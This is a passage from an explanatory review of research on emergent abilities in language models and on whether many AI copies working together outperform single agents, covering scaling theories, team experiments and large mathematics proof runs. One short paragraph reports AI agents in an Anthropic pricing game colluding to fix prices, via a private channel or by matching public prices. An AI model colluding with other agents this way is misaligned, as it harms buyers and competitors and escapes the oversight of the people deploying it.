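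One of the hard questions shows how a model can get worse by learning more. The question is which way heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave a probability of 0.18 to the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", and 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the word "doesn't" were removed. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse than one that guesses, until it learns to handle both.

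Wu and Lo used the pattern to forecast the rise from the results of models below the threshold. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions and averaged them, which worked better than fitting one S-shaped curve to the overall score. But the forecast wasn't blind, because they had located the threshold by eye and chosen curve shapes to suit the pattern they had already seen.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to explain how the loss can fall smoothly as models grow if abilities arrive abruptly. They propose that a network learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first.

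Suppose the kth most common skill is needed to predict a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(a+1)). A model that has learned only the n most common skills still does badly on tokens that require the others. Its remaining loss is proportional to the sum of those shares for every k above n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−a). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size, and the loss falls as a power of size. A smooth scaling law can therefore be the sum of many small drops in loss, one for each skill learned.

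Michaud and colleagues first checked this on an artificial task made of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. For each puzzle, networks below a rough size failed and larger ones succeeded, while the total loss followed a power law.

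The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several models, the largest with 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. They found recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered list. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. This could fit the theory if most tokens depend on several skills, but a theory that fits both sharp and gradual curves is hard to refute. They also warn that the sharp drops might be noise. Repeating the training runs at each size would help to settle this.

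If the theory is roughly right, it answers part of Ord's criticism. The language models' loss was inversely proportional to their size raised to the power 0.083, so a model ten times as large would have ten times as many skills but only about 17% less loss, because predicting text seldom requires the added skills. Loss would therefore badly understate how much a larger model had gained. The theory would not answer Ord's point about cost, since each further tenfold increase is far more expensive than the last.

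### What should count as new

All of this evidence is about the shape of curves, which Krakauer and colleagues think is the wrong place to look for emergence. They argue that in the physics Anderson wrote about, emergence means that a simpler description of a large system becomes good enough to predict it. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows from its mass and pressure without tracking individual molecules. Emergence in this sense does not require a sudden change.

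By that standard, researchers must find a compact internal representation in the network that produces the high test score; the score alone is not enough. Krakauer and colleagues set this requirement partly because training adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit an enormous body of text, whereas water gets its collective behaviour from simple, nearly identical parts. A model's new ability might therefore be just a large collection of separately learned tricks. They compare such a collection to a heap of calculators, which can do a lot of arithmetic but is not a mathematician.

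*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), adopts a similar standard and reports that researchers have not yet applied it to most of the 137 abilities Wei listed. It also concludes that some jumps remain under continuous scoring. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over many runs can then rise smoothly with model size even though no single run has half the ability. A smooth average is therefore weaker evidence against jumps than it appears. A jump between two single runs is also weaker evidence for them, because it may come from the random starting points rather than the difference in size.

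Some researchers have looked for sudden changes during training instead. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with only 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated this from five random starts. The model produced mostly fragments until about 40% of the way through training, when it began to write whole words such as "you". The average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, with no matching break in the loss.

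This sudden change came with more training while the model's size stayed the same, so it doesn't test whether larger models cross thresholds. The change may also be partly due to the scoring. A word counted as correct only if it appeared in the Shakespeare text, so "you" required three correct characters in a row, much like the ten-token answer.

### Forecasting a jump

If changes that look sudden have gradual causes, it should be possible to predict them. The scaling law for loss doesn't predict what test scores a given amount of compute will produce, a gap that *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also identifies. Extrapolating from small models' scores fails when those scores are all zero, because they show no trend.

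van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got round this by making the tests easier. In one version they showed the model the first part of a worked solution, and in another they showed the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model helped to choose each token of the answer. Models that scored near zero without help began to get answers right, and their scores rose smoothly as the hints grew. More help had much the same effect as more compute. The researchers could therefore fit one formula to both, then set the help to zero and the compute to that of a larger model.

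The method was tried on a series of models solving school mathematics problems. Without hints, the models scored near zero until about 10²² operations, which looks like a threshold. The version of the formula with the stronger helper used only models with at most 10²⁰ operations. Its forecast for a model with a thousand times as much compute was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² operations barely improved it. Across several families of models and three tests, hints cut the typical forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

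This is the best evidence so far that an apparent jump can be predictable. It also counts against the strict form of the threshold claim, that smaller models cannot do the task at all, because they could do some of it with a hint. But the larger models already existed when the researchers made these forecasts, and the main results leave out cases where every model in a family scored zero without hints. The two simpler kinds of hint also need worked solutions. The method can only forecast an ability that someone has thought of and written a test for, and Wei and colleagues doubted that anyone knows the full range of tasks that language models can already do.

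## Evidence on many AI copies working at once

Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, which can run copies of the model once training is over. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating one, whatever the model's size. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could generate about 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 5.2 million a second. That is enough for about 100,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each, roughly 15 times the speed of human speech, or for 1.5 million copies at the speed of speech. These figures are probably too high, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training, but a developer can also buy more chips.

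In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects millions of AI copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". To convey the danger, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in about 2027. The 50 million is part of a thought experiment, not a forecast of the number of copies. The scenario is also striking largely because each person in it is so capable, whereas the outweighing claim is about whether many mediocre mathematicians could match a few excellent ones.

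The AI copies Amodei describes can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. A million copies can fairly obviously do a million unrelated tasks, but people dispute what they gain by working together on a single hard problem.

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many AI agents at once brings little benefit, mainly because extra agents add speed more than intelligence. They get through many problems faster but are much less help with harder ones. The distinction is useful but imprecise, since speed can make a problem solvable if it would take one agent a thousand years but a team only one.

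Naam also argues that the returns from extra agents shrink much faster than forecasts of runaway AI progress assume. Extended to a billion agents, the curves from experiments fall orders of magnitude below the curves in those forecasts. But no experiment has used anywhere near a billion agents, so the size of the gap is a guess.

He also points out that much more activity can produce only a little more output. At OpenAI, token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. But experiments also need chips, and a chip shortage would limit the number of experiments however good the agents were. Naam also suspects that machine learning research may be hard to divide, and doubts that copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He admits that there is less data than he would like.

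Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that AI software is improving faster than the research effort needed to improve it is growing, so automated research could speed itself up even with a fixed stock of chips. But it lists the limit on how many experiments those chips can run at once as a major obstacle. The research group Epoch AI also expects automated research to bring a technological explosion, but argues that its timing depends on how quickly people learn to use large amounts of research effort at once.

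### Repeated attempts, shared errors and serial work

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. If each copy succeeds with probability p, and the copies fail independently, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 copies and 99% with 500. This can look like a new ability, although every copy already had some chance of success. If each copy's chance is only 0.1%, it takes ten times as many copies, 1,000, to reach 63%. If each copy has no chance, adding more separate copies doesn't help.

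The formula also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. A vote may not find it, because if 1% of the copies are right and 30% make the same mistake, adding copies makes the mistake more certain to win. Mathematics suits repeated attempts unusually well because a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean.

Copies of one model are also unlikely to fail independently. A 1% success rate could mean that the model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest. A hundred copies would then solve no more problems than one copy does. Averaging the copies' estimates of a quantity has a similar limit. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, the average of k copies is about as accurate as the average of k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. When r is 0.1, a thousand copies and a million copies are both equivalent to about ten independent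 ones.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some idea of how alike copies can be. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 independently named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another test, researchers asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer (a program for drawing realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Different instructions can make copies less alike but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

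Some work can't run in parallel at all. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the resulting limit, which mempko, in *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, applies to AI. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, n copies finish it faster than one copy by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

When s is 5%, ten copies are 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 copies are 16.8 times as fast and 1,000 copies are 19.6 times as fast. The speedup stays below 20 times however many copies are added. Under all these limits, a larger team gets less than a proportional gain, whereas under Lanchester's square law a larger army gets more than a proportional gain in strength. A faster or more capable model, unlike extra copies, also shortens the sequential part.

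### Teams against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether teams beat single agents with the same total computing budget. They compared one agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and pooled their answers. In the others, they debated, took orders from a coordinator, or combined the two.

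On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent, but results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for one agent. Different agents could look into news, company filings and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, the best kind of team 35%, and agents working separately 17%. To craft a wall, one agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made it. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which everyone could already see, and spent its budget on messages about them.

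Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The exact cutoff is uncertain because it rests on only six sets of tasks.

The budget explains much of this. Each trial used about 4,800 tokens on average. A single agent took about seven turns, and the fitted curve predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, which would leave about 30 tokens per turn. So the experiment is a good test of splitting one small budget among several agents, but the argument from parallel copies is about adding agents that each have their own budget.

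*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents that shared a log of their findings with the same number of agents working separately. Every agent had a full budget. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games that come without instructions, and the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. Teams of five solved 8.0% of games, while the best of five separate agents solved 2.2%. It took 33 separate agents to match a team of five.

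On one game, none of 64 single agents succeeded, but teams of five won 65% of the time. Having more attempts can't plausibly explain this difference. After 64 failures, a single agent's true success rate is unlikely to be above 5%, and at that rate, at least one of five separate agents would win only about 23% of the time. A single agent given five times the usual budget still did worse than the teams. But when five agents shared one agent's budget, they did worse than the single agent, which fits what Kim and colleagues found.

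This is the best controlled evidence for the interaction claim among AI agents, and it comes close to supporting the threshold claim too. But it is narrow, because the teams solved only four of the 25 games. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now easily do well on the benchmark, so using a better model has helped more than letting agents running the older one communicate.

A second task shows how communication helped. Agents had to write a program that packs irregular shapes made of small squares into the smallest possible rectangle. In the best run, one agent suggested placing each piece where it touched the most neighbours, but its own version was slow and barely improved the score. Another agent read the suggestion, rebuilt the method from scratch and made it fast enough to try every orientation. A third extended the rule to count contact with the rectangle's walls. The team scored 0.945,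 compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents.

The agents could build on one another's work because a scoring program measured which version was better. On a set of command-line tasks without such reliable feedback, two agents that communicated did no better than two working separately.

Results from larger teams are harder to interpret. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the team found were in places where the separate agents had no instructions to look, and in the places both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The same set-up with a different model, Opus 4.8, found only 41 flaws, so the choice of model seems to have mattered a lot.

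Adding agents can also increase the number of tokens each one uses. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* reports that, in tests on building web applications (2026), token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both total token use and token use per agent rose.

### Behaviour that appears only in groups

The interaction claim requires only that a group behave differently from its members, not that it perform better. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents from a larger population and had each choose a name from a list, rewarding the pair if the names matched. Each agent knew only its own recent rounds, but whole populations came to agree on one name. Some populations strongly favoured a particular name even though the agents showed no preference for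 it when tested alone. The bias came from how early matches influenced later choices, so testing a single copy could not have revealed it.

Anthropic saw AI agents collude in a pricing game with three to eight competing sellers. The agents began almost immediately when they had a private channel. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny through a public list.

Groups can also lose an ability that their members have. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among the agents. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. With most of the models, groups were right only 17 to 36% of the time, because they relied on what everyone already knew. Groups running a stronger model, Mythos 5, were right about 85% of the time.

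How well a group of agents copes with size depends on the model. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game, and all the resulting games were bad. With older models, a much smaller share of the agents' changes made it into the finished code as the swarm grew. Agents running several newer models avoided this mainly by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

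### Large runs in mathematics

The most impressive results from many copies come from mathematics, but the companies behind them did not publish comparisons with a single agent. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that they took 11 days, used about six billion output tokens and proved some 29,500 intermediate theorems. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need almost two years to write that much. Using many agents clearly saved time, but the result doesn't show that a single agent would have failed.

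The project includes an informal comparison of ways to organise the agents. In early attempts, the agents lost track of what the others had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which statements depend on which. Columbia DAPLab (2026), at the university where researchers developed the platform, also says that attempts without it failed. A researcher also gave the agents occasional directions, such as which theorem to prioritise.

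Anthropic later repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, as Martin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The agents took 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the original time, and used a third as many tokens. They worked without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance, and used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. But they ran a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved results from the first project. Any of these changes could account for part of the improvement. The drop in tokens is especially unlikely to come from having more agents, since larger teams usually use more tokens to coordinate.

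OpenAI used far more agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September 2026 about 10,000 agents proved that solutions to the equations can break down. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents took about 88 hours and used 2.7 million messages and 130 billion output tokens, or about 13 million tokens per agent. Each agent's share was thousands of times the token budget of a whole team in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would take about 41 years to write all 130 billion tokens, though it might need fewer, since a team also writes messages and duplicates work.

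The model's quality mattered at least as much in OpenAI's decision to try. The company said one reason for starting was a "step change" in its internal model's performance, along with rumours that others had solved similar problems. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". People had also laid some of the groundwork, and Scientific American traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. To isolate the effect of the number of agents, OpenAI would have to give the same model the same problem with one, a hundred and 10,000 agents, and repeat each run.

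Running many copies of a model can also make it look more capable, because the copies can try more problems. If a model can solve one open problem in ten, a company that gives 1,000 problems to separate copies could announce about 100 results. The model would look much more remarkable than if it had tried only ten problems, though its ability would be the same. None of those results would show that copies working together can solve a problem that one copy never could.
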